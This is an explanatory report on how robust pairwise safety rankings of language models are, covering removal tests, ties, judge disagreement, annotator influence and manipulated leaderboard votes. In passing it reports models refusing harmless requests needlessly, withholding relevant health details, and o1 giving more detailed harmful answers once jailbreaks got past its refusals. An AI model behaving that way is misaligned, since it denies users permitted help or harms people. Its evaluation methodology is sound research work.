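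Across the 12 models in the paper's results table, preference score and harmlessness failure rate are almost uncorrelated (about −0.06). A figure in the paper gives a correlation of −0.61, but the values in the table don't reproduce it. Individual votes agreed with the harmlessness ratings more often than the table's correlation suggests. The preferred answer had the higher harmlessness rating in 54% of the votes that Elhassan and colleagues analysed and the lower one in only 4%. In the other 42%, the clinician gave both answers the same harmlessness rating, so something else must have decided the vote. Clarity, completeness and length together predicted the votes slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did.

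Elhassan and colleagues also refitted the ranking after reversing every vote for an answer that the same clinician had rated as less harmless or less accurate. These made up at most about 6% of the votes with full ratings, but reversing them noticeably changed the order, and several of the more cautious models moved up. This is the closest published work to a removal test on safety preferences, but Elhassan and colleagues chose votes that contradicted the clinicians' ratings, not votes that most affected first place, and did not look for the smallest set that would change the leader.

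### Why so many safety comparisons are ties

When both answers are acceptable, a judge has little basis for calling one safer. We can see how common this is from a study in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a 2025 OpenAI paper on a training method that rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits. Three to five people reviewed each pair of answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They scored each answer's safety separately, from 0 to 3, and chose between the two answers only for helpfulness and for the balance between helpfulness and safety.

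Reviewers gave a safe score, 2 or 3, to 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's. Both answers must have been safe in at least 75% of cases, even if the two models never failed on the same prompt. A vote based only on whether each answer was safe would therefore have tied at least that often.

| Evaluation | Share with no difference in safety | What counts as no difference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 against GPT-4o | 12% | Red teamers chose "equally safe", after OpenAI excluded conversations with no unsafe answer |
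| Elhassan and colleagues | 42% | The clinician gave both answers the same harmlessness rating |
| HUMAINE | 65% | The participant chose a tie on trust, ethics and safety |
| *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, GPT-5 against o3 | At least 75% | The reviewer rated both answers safe |

The share of ties depends on how the evaluator chooses prompts and records judgements. Red teamers look for prompts that make models fail, so their comparisons end in ties less often than those of people discussing everyday topics such as recipes. A finer scale also separates more answers, so the reviewers' four-point scale would break some of the ties in the last row.

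Ties also lower the fraction of comparisons that must be removed to reverse a ranking. Suppose two models meet 1,000 times and the leader wins 55% of the decided comparisons. With 10% ties, the leader has 495 wins to 405, and removing 91 of its wins reverses the order. With 65% ties, it has about 193 wins to 158, and removing 36 is enough.

Studies sometimes report wins and ties as one figure, which makes the margin hard to see. *SEDATE* (2026), a paper on reducing aggression in language models across languages, finds its new method safer overall. Judges compared 70 pairs of answers in seven languages and chose the answer less likely to cause harm. The new method's answer was at least as safe as the best alternative's in 76% of pairs, or about 53, so it lost about 17. If none of the 53 were ties, reversing the result would require removing 37 wins. If 36 were ties, the two methods would have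 17 wins each.

An evaluation can also force a judge to pick a winner when two answers are equally safe. *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (2025) includes instructions for a judge model to rank two models by the harmlessness of their answers, and the instructions don't mention ties. If the judge has to rank two harmless answers, small differences in style could decide the result. The number of decisive comparisons would then overstate the amount of evidence about safety.

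Developers have also used judgements of harmlessness to train models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* cites two earlier methods: Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which combines signals about helpfulness and harmlessness, and *Safe RLHF* (2023), which aims to keep harm within a limit. Such training data can record which answer people considered safer without showing which of two candidate models is safer overall.

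### Counting violations

Most published safety tests give a model a set of dangerous requests and count how often its answers break a rule, rather than collecting preferences between answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card includes one safety comparison decided by votes. It also reports counts or rates of failure for disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), prompt injection, factual errors and deception.

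Public safety rankings often work this way too. *A Safety Report*, an evaluation of models released in 2026, ranks GPT-5.2 first with an average of 91.59% safe answers on standard benchmarks, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 88.06%. Prolific runs an alignment leaderboard, separate from HUMAINE's votes, that scores how models behave in 904 scenarios. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports rates by category for two versions of the same model. Between August and October 2025, the share of safe answers to requests that combine images and text rose from 98.2% to 99.0% for hate but fell from 100% to 99.5% for attack planning. A single overall vote would not show that the two categories moved in opposite directions.

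When two models answer the same prompts, comparing their violation counts amounts to a pairwise contest with many ties. A model wins a prompt if its answer is safe and the other's isn't, and the prompt is a tie if both answers are safe or both are unsafe. The winner's margin is the difference between the two violation counts. In the study of GPT-5 and o3, where reviewers rated 90% and 85% of answers safe, the margin is about 5% of the judgements. Three to five reviewers assessed each of 2,000 prompts, making 6,000 to 10,000 judgements in total, so reversing the result would take roughly 300 to 500 removals.

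This equivalence also shows how misleading a removal fraction can be when failures are rare. In one jailbreak test in the GPT-5 card, on prompts about non-violent crime, 99.5% of GPT-5's answers and 98.5% of o3's were safe. At those rates, GPT-5 would fail on five of every 1,000 prompts and o3 on 15. Removing 11 prompts on which only o3 failed, or 1.1% of the data, would reverse their order. Yet GPT-5's failure rate was a third of o3's, and an evaluator would need a good reason to discard 11 of the 15 prompts that o3 failed. Reversing GPT-5's lead in the attack-planning votes requires removing about 30% of the data, but that doesn't make that lead a stronger or more important result.

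### Votes and violation counts can disagree

The o3-mini card includes both safety votes and results from a public competition, run by the company Gray Swan, in which outside users tried to break the models' safeguards. The two tests give different impressions of o3-mini.

| | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over GPT-4o, rated by other red teamers | – | 82.8% | 83.1% |
| Red teamers' queries refused | 34.2% | 63.5% | 56% |
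| Successful attacks in the competition | 4.0% | 1.9% | 3.6% |

According to the votes, o3-mini is about as safe as o1 and much safer than GPT-4o. But attacks succeeded on o3-mini almost as often as on GPT-4o, and about twice as often as on o1. The competition used different prompts and attackers, so the results don't contradict each other, but a developer's ranking of the three models could depend on which kind of test it uses.

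The o1 card reports a similar disagreement. Red teamers found o1 safer than GPT-4o about twice as often as the reverse, but in Gray Swan's competition 6% of attempts to get harmful text from o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI found that once an attack got past o1's refusals, o1 gave longer and more detailed answers, which led to more severe violations. Attempts to get malicious code succeeded less often against o1 (5%) than against GPT-4o (6%).

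Refusals probably explain part of the difference between votes and violation counts. When a red teamer asks for something dangerous, a refusal usually looks safer than an answer, so a model that refuses more should win more votes, and a useless model that refused everything could do very well. OpenAI treats GPT-4o's lower refusal rate as support for the voting result, but notes that models should not necessarily refuse all of those queries.

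Judges don't always reward refusals, though. Red teamers sometimes preferred GPT-4o because it explained its refusals more fully than o1. On health questions, o1 sometimes held back relevant personal details because of its safety rules, and some judges thought this made the answer less safe. When judges rate helpfulness instead of safety, the same refusal can count against the model. The grading scale in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives a flat refusal the lowest helpfulness score. Refusals had almost no influence on the clinicians' votes, probably because the models rarely refused.

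OpenAI's newer summaries treat responding safely to unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals of harmless ones as separate qualities. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at both. A single vote for the safer answer can't show that a model needlessly refuses fewer harmless requests.

A vote also doesn't record how bad a failure was, and severity can vary widely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* includes a test on 620 biological-risk prompts, in which a grading model rated the severity of each unsafe answer. It classed 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A removal test on two models can't correct for severity, because it deletes only the leader's wins, and the leader's worst answers are among its losses. A model could therefore pass the test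 easily even if one of its answers was catastrophic.

### What decides a release

OpenAI does not formally use votes or violation counts to decide whether to release a model. Its rule for o1 and o3-mini allowed release only if a model's risk after safeguards was medium or lower in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Under a later version of the rules, described in the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI's safety advisers found that neither model had reached the "High" capability threshold in any of three areas. OpenAI decided to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and activated extra safeguards. OpenAI's 2026 *GPT-5.6 August Updates* also bases the choice of safeguards on capability assessments.

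OpenAI used the votes to compare a new model with an older one and to help staff find prompts on which the new model seemed less safe. It also used data from the GPT-5 contest to improve its safeguards. So the example of a developer who releases whichever model wins a safety vote helps explain the removal test, but it doesn't match OpenAI's published rules. Other companies may give votes more weight.

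### The test that nobody seems to have run

Nobody appears to have published a test that removes comparisons from safety preference data, although a limited search could have missed one. Huang and colleagues tested public rankings of answer quality, so their results are only indirect evidence about safety rankings.

The mathematical part of the argument is strong because the mathematics is the same whether the judge chose the safer answer or the better one. The argument is weaker on the size of the effect, which depends on the margins, the ties and the number of models. HUMAINE has many models and many ties, so its safety ranking could easily be as fragile as a public leaderboard. OpenAI's contests with GPT-4o had only two or three models and large margins, so removing a few comparisons would not have changed the results.

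HUMAINE is also the best dataset for the test, because Prolific has released the individual judgements. Each row records the two models, the dimension, and the participant's choice of either model or a tie. OpenAI's cards give percentages instead of individual votes, and Elhassan and colleagues favour sharing only aggregate statistics and selected examples from the clinicians' data.

The data have grown since the study. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes a version with 174,000 votes on 33 models, and the public file now covers 42 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. An auditor would select the rows for trust, ethics and safety and test the top-ranked model against each of the other 41.

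The auditor would first have to choose which ranking to test. Prolific's model gives ties their own probability, adjusts for participants' age, ethnicity and politics, and weights the results to match census data. Huang and colleagues' software counts a tie as half a win and makes no such adjustments, so the two methods could put different models first even with every vote included. Testing Prolific's published ranking would require repeating its full method in every refit. Testing a plain Bradley–Terry ranking would be much quicker, but the result would apply only to that ranking.

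## Which comparisons could plausibly be missing or wrong

If deleting 41 comparisons reverses a safety ranking, the developer still has to judge whether 41 such comparisons could have been mistaken, or missing if the evaluator had asked slightly different people. The number of mistaken votes matters less than whether most of them favour the same model.

### Careless votes

The two votes that decide first place on Chatbot Arena both look like mistakes, but two votes are too few to show how common mistakes are. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) say they have no way of estimating what share of Arena's visitors vote carelessly, so they simulated several shares. They gave random labels to 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes in a public Arena dataset of about 55,000 and tracked the ranks of three models, but did not test first place. At 10%, Llama-2-13b-chat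 rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st.

Random votes reduce a clear lead far less than the worst deletions do. In the earlier contest of 5,200 wins to 4,800, replacing a random 1,000 votes with coin tosses shrinks the lead by a tenth on average, from 400 to 360, with a standard deviation of about 44, so a reversal is practically impossible. Yet deleting 401 of the leader's wins, or reversing 201 of them, changes the leader. Mistakes could have put the wrong model first only if the leader has at least 201 more mistaken wins than its rival.

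Mistakes can favour one model in this way when judges reward something other than safety. In about a fifth of the clinicians' votes that Elhassan and colleagues analysed, the chosen answer scored no higher than the other on any of the safety criteria they examined. The winning answers also tended to be longer, so a model that writes long answers could win many such votes.

### How much judges disagree about safety

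Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

Agreement about safety ranges from nearly perfect to poor. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people received each harmful request, the full answer and a rubric, and agreed on whether the answer was unsafe in 182 of 183 cases. *DisaBench* (2026), which tests for harms to disabled people, found much less agreement, especially about pitying answers. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues asked three reviewers whether attacks on two Anthropic models had succeeded. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared two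 people and a judge model on 1,050 answers, and *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three automated safety judges.

| Study | Judgement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* | Unsafe or not, two people | 0.96 |
| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | Harmful or not, two people and a judge model | 0.72 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Attack succeeded or not, three reviewers | 0.55 |
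| *RAG-Safety-Bench* | Safe or not, pairs of judge models | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| *DisaBench* | Harmful or safe, pairs of people | 0.31 on average |

These values are only roughly comparable, because kappa also depends on how common harmful answers are in the sample.

Some disagreement comes from judges having different thresholds for harm. Of the 1,050 answers in the second row, one person marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. That difference, 5.5% of the answers, is about as large as the gap in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, where reviewers scored 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's as safe. If one judge had rated mostly one model's answers and the other judge mostly the other model's, their thresholds alone could have produced a gap that large. Pairwise comparison largely avoids this problem because the same judge sees both answers.

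Judges often disagree about which answer is better. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Suppose one answer in every pair was better, and each person picked it with probability q, independently of everyone else. Two people would then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 63% implies a q of about 0.75, so each person would pick the worse answer about a quarter of the time.

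At that error rate, a contest of 1,000 comparisons would contain about 250 wrong votes, six times the 41 that must be deleted to reverse a 520 to 480 result. But if judges erred equally often in both directions, the errors would have roughly halved the leader's true margin. A high error rate is therefore weak evidence against a ranking unless the evaluator has reason to think the errors favoured the leader.

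One person's judgments can also change when a request is reworded. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100, including three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. An evaluator who repeated a safety contest with the same judges and slightly reworded prompts should expect some votes to change.

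### Removing a whole person or a whole prompt

In some safety datasets, a few people supplied most of the data. About 50 of the 324 crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' dataset made about 80% of its 38,961 attacks. When Anthropic first chose regular workers for the project described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data, or 4% each on average. That 4% is larger than the share of votes whose removal changed the leader in any of the nine rankings Huang and colleagues tested. HUMAINE, by contrast, has barely more than one comparison per participant.

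A single misunderstanding can make all of a person's votes wrong. Anthropic's workers, for example, used two very similar screens. On one they picked the more helpful and honest answer, and on the other, used for red teaming, they picked the more harmful one. A worker who confused the two would have reversed every vote.

To test for this kind of dependence, an evaluator can make the person the unit of removal. The influence of person g is approximately the sum of the influence scores of that person's comparisons:

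Ψ_g = Σ ψₙ, over all comparisons n made by g

The evaluator sorts annotators by this sum, deletes all comparisons from those who contribute most to the leader's lead, and refits. Suppose the leader has won 520 to 480, and one annotator made 100 of the 1,000 comparisons.

| | Leader's wins | Rival's wins | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 520 | 480 | 0.080 |
| The prolific annotator | 75 | 25 | – |
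| Everyone else | 445 | 455 | −0.022 |

Each of the leader's wins has an influence score of 1/520, or 0.0019, so no single vote accounts for more than about 2.5% of the gap. The annotator's votes have a total influence of 75/520 − 25/480, or 0.092, which is more than the whole gap, so removing them all puts the rival first.

The effect of removing an annotator depends on their net contribution to the lead, not just on how many comparisons they made. If another annotator had made 150 comparisons and split them 78 to 72, deleting them would reduce the lead by only 6, leaving 442 wins to 408, the same ratio as before.

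This deletion removes 100 votes from one annotator, more than the 41 that would have been enough if chosen individually, because it also discards 25 that favoured the rival. But one confused annotator is more plausible than 41 separate mistakes that all favour one model, which would require a common cause or an unlikely coincidence. The evaluator should therefore report the number of people removed as well as the number of votes, since the vote count alone makes the ranking look harder to overturn.

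Proving that a ranking survives is also much easier when the evaluator removes whole people instead of single comparisons. There are only 15,275 ways to remove up to four of 25 judges, so with a few models an evaluator can refit the ranking after each removal. If the leader stays first every time, this proves, without approximation, that removing any four judges cannot change the leader. In OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with o3, which had 25 red teamers, reversing the result would require removing about 30% of the ratings. If everyone contributed equally, each person supplied 4%, so removing any seven people would remove only 28% and could not reverse the result.

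The evaluator can also group comparisons by prompt. When several judges see the same prompt, an ambiguous or badly worded one can affect all their votes, so the evaluator should delete those votes together. Votes on closely related prompts may also need to be deleted together. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some workers, who were paid by the task, produced many attacks by filling in the blanks of a single template.

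The main findings about which kinds of model were harder to attack also held up in a reanalysis that accounted for unusually prolific and unusually effective workers. A statistical adjustment isn't the same as deleting the workers whose removal would most change the findings, but the result shows that a conclusion need not be fragile just because a few workers supplied much of the data.

### Asking different people

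The missing votes may also belong to people the evaluator never asked. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, ranked 21 models using conversations with 1,246 people from many countries. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. The order also changed with the subject of conversation. Zephyr-7B did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in ordinary ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

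Some of these shifts are probably due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, the top ten models were nearly tied, so any small group would rank them somewhat differently.

HUMAINE gives better evidence because its samples are larger. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34, but fifth among Americans over 55 and tenth among Britons over 55. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall leader, came first in the older groups. These differences seem to concern general preference, so they don't show that older and younger people disagree as much about safety.

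Language may matter even more. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* uses about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models. When it ranked models separately for each language family, the top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok-4, one of those five, came last among users of Afro-Asiatic languages. But the analysis included groups with as few as 50 votes, fewer than the number of models in the full dataset, so many positions in the smallest groups must be very uncertain.

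A removal fraction is a poor guide to how a different mix of voters would change a ranking. Suppose half of 1,000 comparisons come from people under 35, who prefer the leader 290 to 210, and half from older people, who prefer its rival 270 to 230. The leader wins 520 to 480 overall, so deleting 41 of its votes reverses the ranking. Changing the age mix reverses it only if older people make up more than two-thirds of the population. Producing that mix by deletion would mean discarding at random more than 250 of the younger people's votes, or a quarter of the data. The worst-case figure of 4.1% therefore greatly overstates how easily a different age mix would reverse the ranking. An evaluator who knows who the users will be can reweight the votes to match them and check which model leads.

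### Votes cast to change the ranking

People who want a particular model to win can also manipulate open leaderboards. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Min and colleagues in which adding a few hundred manipulated votes to about 1.7 million significantly changed the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. Zhao and colleagues found that each of their three test models rose by at least four places when 10% of the votes in their dataset favoured it.

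*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) recommends requiring voters to prove who they are, limiting how fast they can vote, and improving the detection of malicious activity. Its researchers worked with the Chatbot Arena team on defences. Zhao and colleagues report that the site already used bot detection and limited daily votes from each internet address. They also suggest reputation systems and asking voters to explain their choices. Written explanations would also help an auditor tell a slip from a considered judgement.

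Outsiders can't easily add votes to a private safety evaluation, since the developer recruits the judges. The developer's own staff are a more likely source of bias, because they also choose the prompts and decide which records to exclude. In a contest between two models, adding 41 wins for the runner-up changes the lead by as much as deleting 41 of the leader's wins, so the number of removals needed to change the result is also the number of extra votes needed.

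### The case against deleting influential votes

In safety data, discarding a small flipping set as noise can remove the most important evidence. When a generally safe model gives a dangerous answer, it will often lose to a much weaker model, and such upsets tend to have a large influence on the ranking.

Suppose, in the earlier example with models A, B and C, B lost to the much weaker C because B explained how to make a poison and C refused. Deleting that comparison would move B towards first place by discarding its worst answer. Similarly, deleting a leader's one loss to a weak model could hide the only serious failure the evaluation found.

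Because failures are rare, a rule that removes surprising votes would remove a large share of the votes that record failures. Fewer than 4% of the answers in the dataset behind *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* were harmful. Failures can also cluster by topic. In the study by Elhassan and colleagues, clinicians gave failing marks for harmlessness or accuracy to 89.9% of answers about heart traces, but only 0.5% of answers in endocrinology. A bad answer about a heart trace might look like an anomaly in a ranking that covers all of medicine, even though a cardiologist should expect it.

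Deleting unusual judges has similar risks. The annotators for *DisaBench* gave their highest harm ratings to categories that matched their own experience of disability, so an annotator who disagrees with the others may be the one who recognises the harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The less consistent half had given ratings about 13 points lower on average, so removing such people made the remaining group stricter. They say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves the models trained on these data. Zhao and colleagues argue that even arbitrary votes carry information, because such votes indicate that two models perform about equally well on many requests.

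Correcting only the influential votes can also create a false reversal. Suppose 5% of each model's wins were judged wrongly, which is 26 of the leader's 520 and 24 of the rival's 480. An auditor who checks only the votes that keep the leader ahead will correct the 26 errors and put the rival in front, 506 to 494. Checking the rival's wins as well would give the leader 518 to 482, almost the original result.

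A comparison's high influence on the ranking is a reason to read it closely, along with similar comparisons that favoured the other model. Excluding it requires a separate reason that would apply whichever model had won, such as a garbled record or proof that the judge misread the task.

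## Running a removal test before choosing the safer model

It is better to make the choices behind a removal test before running it, because an evaluator who already knows which votes keep a model in first place can easily find reasons to keep or discard them. The following invented evaluation shows how much those choices affect the result.

A developer has two candidate models, A and B, and judges compare their answers to 2,000 prompts. The judges call 1,900 of the comparisons ties, choose A as safer in 60 and B in 40. The 95% share of ties is higher than the 65% that Petrova and colleagues recorded for safety, but it could occur if both models answer nearly every prompt safely.

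A leads B by 60 wins to 40. Deleting 20 of A's wins would only tie the models, so putting B ahead takes at least 21 deletions. Ties don't change the lead, so only the 100 decisive comparisons contribute to its standard error, which is √100, or 10. A's lead is therefore 2.0 standard errors, which is borderline evidence, with a p-value of 0.046 by the usual approximation and 0.057 by an exact binomial test.

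Software can easily miscalculate the standard error. If it counts each tie as half a win for each model and then treats all 2,000 results as coin tosses, it gives a standard error of √2,000, or about 45, which makes A seem only 0.45 standard errors ahead. Bootstrapping the 2,000 comparisons gives the correct figure.

### Which total to divide by

The 21 deletions are 1.05% of all comparisons but 21% of the decisive ones. The share of decisive comparisons is the better headline figure because extra ties don't lower it. Adding 200 harmless prompts that all ended in ties would lower the share of all comparisons to 0.95%, below the 1% rule of thumb from economics, even though no one's judgment of either model had changed. Giving both figures is still useful because Huang and colleagues calculate their percentages from all comparisons.

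The ties still matter, because some of them may be mistakes. If judges overlooked a flaw in A's answer in 21 of the 1,900 ties, B should have led 61 to 60. Deleting ties would never reveal this. The evaluator could instead ask experts to reread 300 ties chosen at random. If the experts find none in which B's answer was safer, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the ties, or 19, should have gone to B, which is too few to reverse the order on their own.

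The number of ties also depends on the judge. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries, whereas people call ties in 30–40% of Arena's comparisons. If a similar judge replaced the human judges in the example, about 1,815 of the ties would become wins for A or B. If it decided those cases at random, they would typically shift the lead by about 43, more than twice A's margin, and B would come first about one time in three.

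### What to settle before the test

Broderick and colleagues warn that conclusions which depend on a few observations are more exposed to p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives a desired result, even when nobody intends it. A removal test leaves room for the same thing. Before seeing the votes, the evaluator should write down:

- the ranking rule, including any penalty on large scores and any weights for judges or prompts
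- how the rule treats ties
- what counts as one removal: a single comparison, everything from one judge, or everything on one prompt
- the removal fraction α, with a reason for it
- the claim under test, such as first place, or first place by a stated margin.

The treatment of ties can change the order only when there are more than two models. Some evidence supports leaving ties out. Tang and colleagues tested four rating systems with and without rating updates after ties. Ignoring ties improved the systems' predictions of later results, including ties, but only by 0.5–3% on average in relative terms. Ignoring the same number of comparisons at random made almost no difference. Researchers disagree, however, about what ties mean. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, reports that ties concentrate between closely matched models, whereas Tang and colleagues found almost no such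 pattern.

The choice of claim can matter more than anything else on the list. In the example, one must delete between one and 21 of A's wins, depending on the claim.

| Claim | Fewest deletions that overturn it | Share of decisive comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A leads by at least 1.96 standard errors | 1 | 1% |
| A wins at least 55% of decisive comparisons | 12 | 12% |
| A ranks first | 21 | 21% |

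A developer who will switch to A only if it is clearly safer should test the claim that A leads by a specific margin, since first place alone would not justify the switch.

No value of α suits every evaluation. *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery*, a review of 84 fragility-index studies, reports that medical researchers have not agreed on a threshold for that index either, and that comparing it with the number of patients lost to follow-up is more practical. An evaluator can similarly compare the number of removals that changes the ranking with the number of comparisons that judges skipped, software failed to save or staff excluded.

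That comparison needs care because changing an outcome has a different effect from adding a missing one. The review mentions a hypothetical trial with an index of four in which seven extra patients were needed to erase the significance. *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?* criticises fragility reviews for treating the two numbers as interchangeable. In the example, reversing 11 of A's wins is enough to put B ahead, but B would need 21 wins from missing comparisons to get ahead.

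The reason the data are missing also matters. *On clinical trial fragility due to patients lost to follow up* notes that a trial may give biased results when patients drop out of its two arms for different reasons. Suppose 30 comparisons are missing from the example. If they resembled the rest, only one or two would have been decisive, too few to reverse the order. But if judges closed the page when an answer disturbed them, the missing comparisons may mostly involve dangerous answers from one model. The evaluator would then have a good reason to set the limit at 30 deletions, or 1.5% of all comparisons, and A would lose first place in the test.

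### How to word the result

The evaluator may find a flipping set, prove that none exists up to some size, or do neither.

| Result | Wording that fits | Wording that claims too much |
|---|---|---|
| A refit confirms a flipping set | "Deleting these 21 comparisons puts B first." | "B is safer." "The ranking is wrong." |
| A proof rules out small flipping sets | "Under this ranking rule, no deletion of 20 or fewer of these comparisons puts B first." | "A is safer." "The ranking is robust." |
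| A search finds nothing and there is no proof | "We searched for sets of up to 30 comparisons and found none that changes the leader. One may exist." | "The ranking survives the removal of 30 comparisons." |

With two models, counting shows that removing 21 comparisons can flip the ranking and proves that removing 20 cannot. With many unevenly paired models, such proofs are hard to obtain, so a search is more likely to end without one. In that case, Huang and colleagues' software prints the suitably careful message that the ranking "was not found to be" non-robust.

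The smallest known flipping set may also be larger than the limit, while the proof covers fewer deletions than the limit. Suppose the limit is 30 deletions, the smallest known flipping set has 45 comparisons, and the proof rules out a flip only for up to 12 deletions. Whether first place survives 30 deletions is then unknown, and the evaluator should say so and publish both bounds.

For the invented evaluation, a full statement could read: "Judges preferred A 60 times and B 40 times, and called 1,900 ties. A leads by 2.0 standard errors. The smallest deletion that puts B first is 21 of A's wins, which is 21% of decisive comparisons and 1.05% of all comparisons. We set a limit of 30 deletions in advance because 30 comparisons are missing. Since 21 is within that limit, A's first place does not survive our test."

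A is still the recommended model despite this result, because it has more wins and, without other information, is the better guess. In MIT News, Broderick concludes only that if first place depends on two or three votes, one can't assume the leader will consistently outperform the other models in use.

### What would make first place harder to overturn

As in any contest between two models, more votes of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval but would not raise the share of votes that must be deleted to reverse the result. With four times the data, reversing A's lead would take 81 deletions instead of 21. The larger margin helps against a fixed number of bad votes, such as those from one confused judge, but not against mistakes that grow in proportion to the data.

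Lee gives a formula for how many votes a comparison needs. If the better model wins a share 0.5 + δ of decisive comparisons, an evaluator needs about

n = 2.63/δ²

decisive comparisons for a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. For a true win rate of 60%, that is 263 decisive comparisons, or about 5,300 in total if 95% are ties. The invented evaluation had only about an even chance of a significant result. If it had found none, Lee's advice would be to call the evaluation underpowered, not to call the models equal. Lee also suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive comparisons. But with 50 comparisons the estimate has a standard error of 0.07, so a pilot can identify a large margin but can't measure a small one.

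Huang and colleagues recommend prompts that separate the models better, more careful judges, and richer feedback than a single choice, but they did not test these remedies. Harder prompts would break some ties. If half of the 2,000 comparisons were decisive and A still won 60% of them, reversing the order would take 201 deletions. That is 10% of all comparisons instead of 1%, but still only 20% of the decisive ones. The share of decisive comparisons that must be deleted rises only if A's win rate does.

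Evidence that curated prompts widen the margin is mixed. Lee concludes that they do, after comparing MT-bench's fixed questions with Chatbot Arena's open-ended ones. For the same pairs of models, the variance in win rates between prompts was about 1.5 times as large on Chatbot Arena. But the median δ was higher on Chatbot Arena (0.32) than on MT-bench (0.29), contrary to Lee's conclusion. Those medians cover different pairs of models, so they don't settle the question either. An evaluator looking for more discriminating prompts must also avoid choosing them by which model they favour.

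More accurate judges could make the ranking much harder to overturn. The rate of agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers suggests that each person picked the worse answer about a quarter of the time. If the judges in the example made mistakes at that rate, equally in both directions, A's observed win rate of 60% would come from a true rate of 70%. With judges who made no mistakes, the share of decisive comparisons one would have to delete to erase A's lead would then double from about 20% to about 40%.

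Weighting comparisons by how much safer one answer is can make first place easier to overturn. Suppose A wins 60 comparisons and B wins 40, but A gave dangerous instructions in two of the comparisons it lost. If the evaluator gives each of those two a weight of 20, B leads 78 to 60. Deleting either one puts A ahead, 60 to 58. B's lead depends on those two comparisons, but A's dangerous answers in them may be the best reason not to release A.

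### Reporting more than one leader

A developer can ask for a set of leading models instead of a single winner. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, give a rule for choosing this set and prove that it is stable. They designed it for software that assigns labels, but it works on any list of scores. A model enters the set if moving the scores by a distance of less than ε could put it first by a margin of at least ε/√2. With two models, the rule selects both whenever their scores differ by less than ε/√2.

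If two lists of scores are less than ε apart, the rule guarantees that the sets it reports for them share at least one model. The evaluator therefore needs to know how much a deletion can change the scores. When the scores are shares of n votes, *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (Liang, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit of √2/n for one deletion. For the 100 decisive votes in the example, ε is then 0.014, and the rule reports both models only if their shares are less than one percentage point apart. A is 20 points ahead, so the rule reports A alone.

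This guarantee covers one deletion, but reversing the order takes 21 deletions. The same argument extends to larger deletions, because deleting k votes moves the shares by at most √2 × k/n. Protecting against any 21 deletions requires ε to be slightly above 0.297. The rule then reports both models, because their gap of 0.20 is smaller than the required 0.21.

Bradley–Terry scores need an extra step, because a single deletion can make a score infinite. The evaluator can rank many random subsets of the data and score each model by how often it comes first. Adrian, Soloff and Willett (2024), in *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax*, use this approach to choose between statistical models. The user picks a tolerance, the largest share of single deletions that may produce a set with no model in common with the original, and calculates ε from it. With two models and an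 unlimited number of subsets, each containing half the data,

ε² = 1 / (2 × tolerance × (n − 1)).

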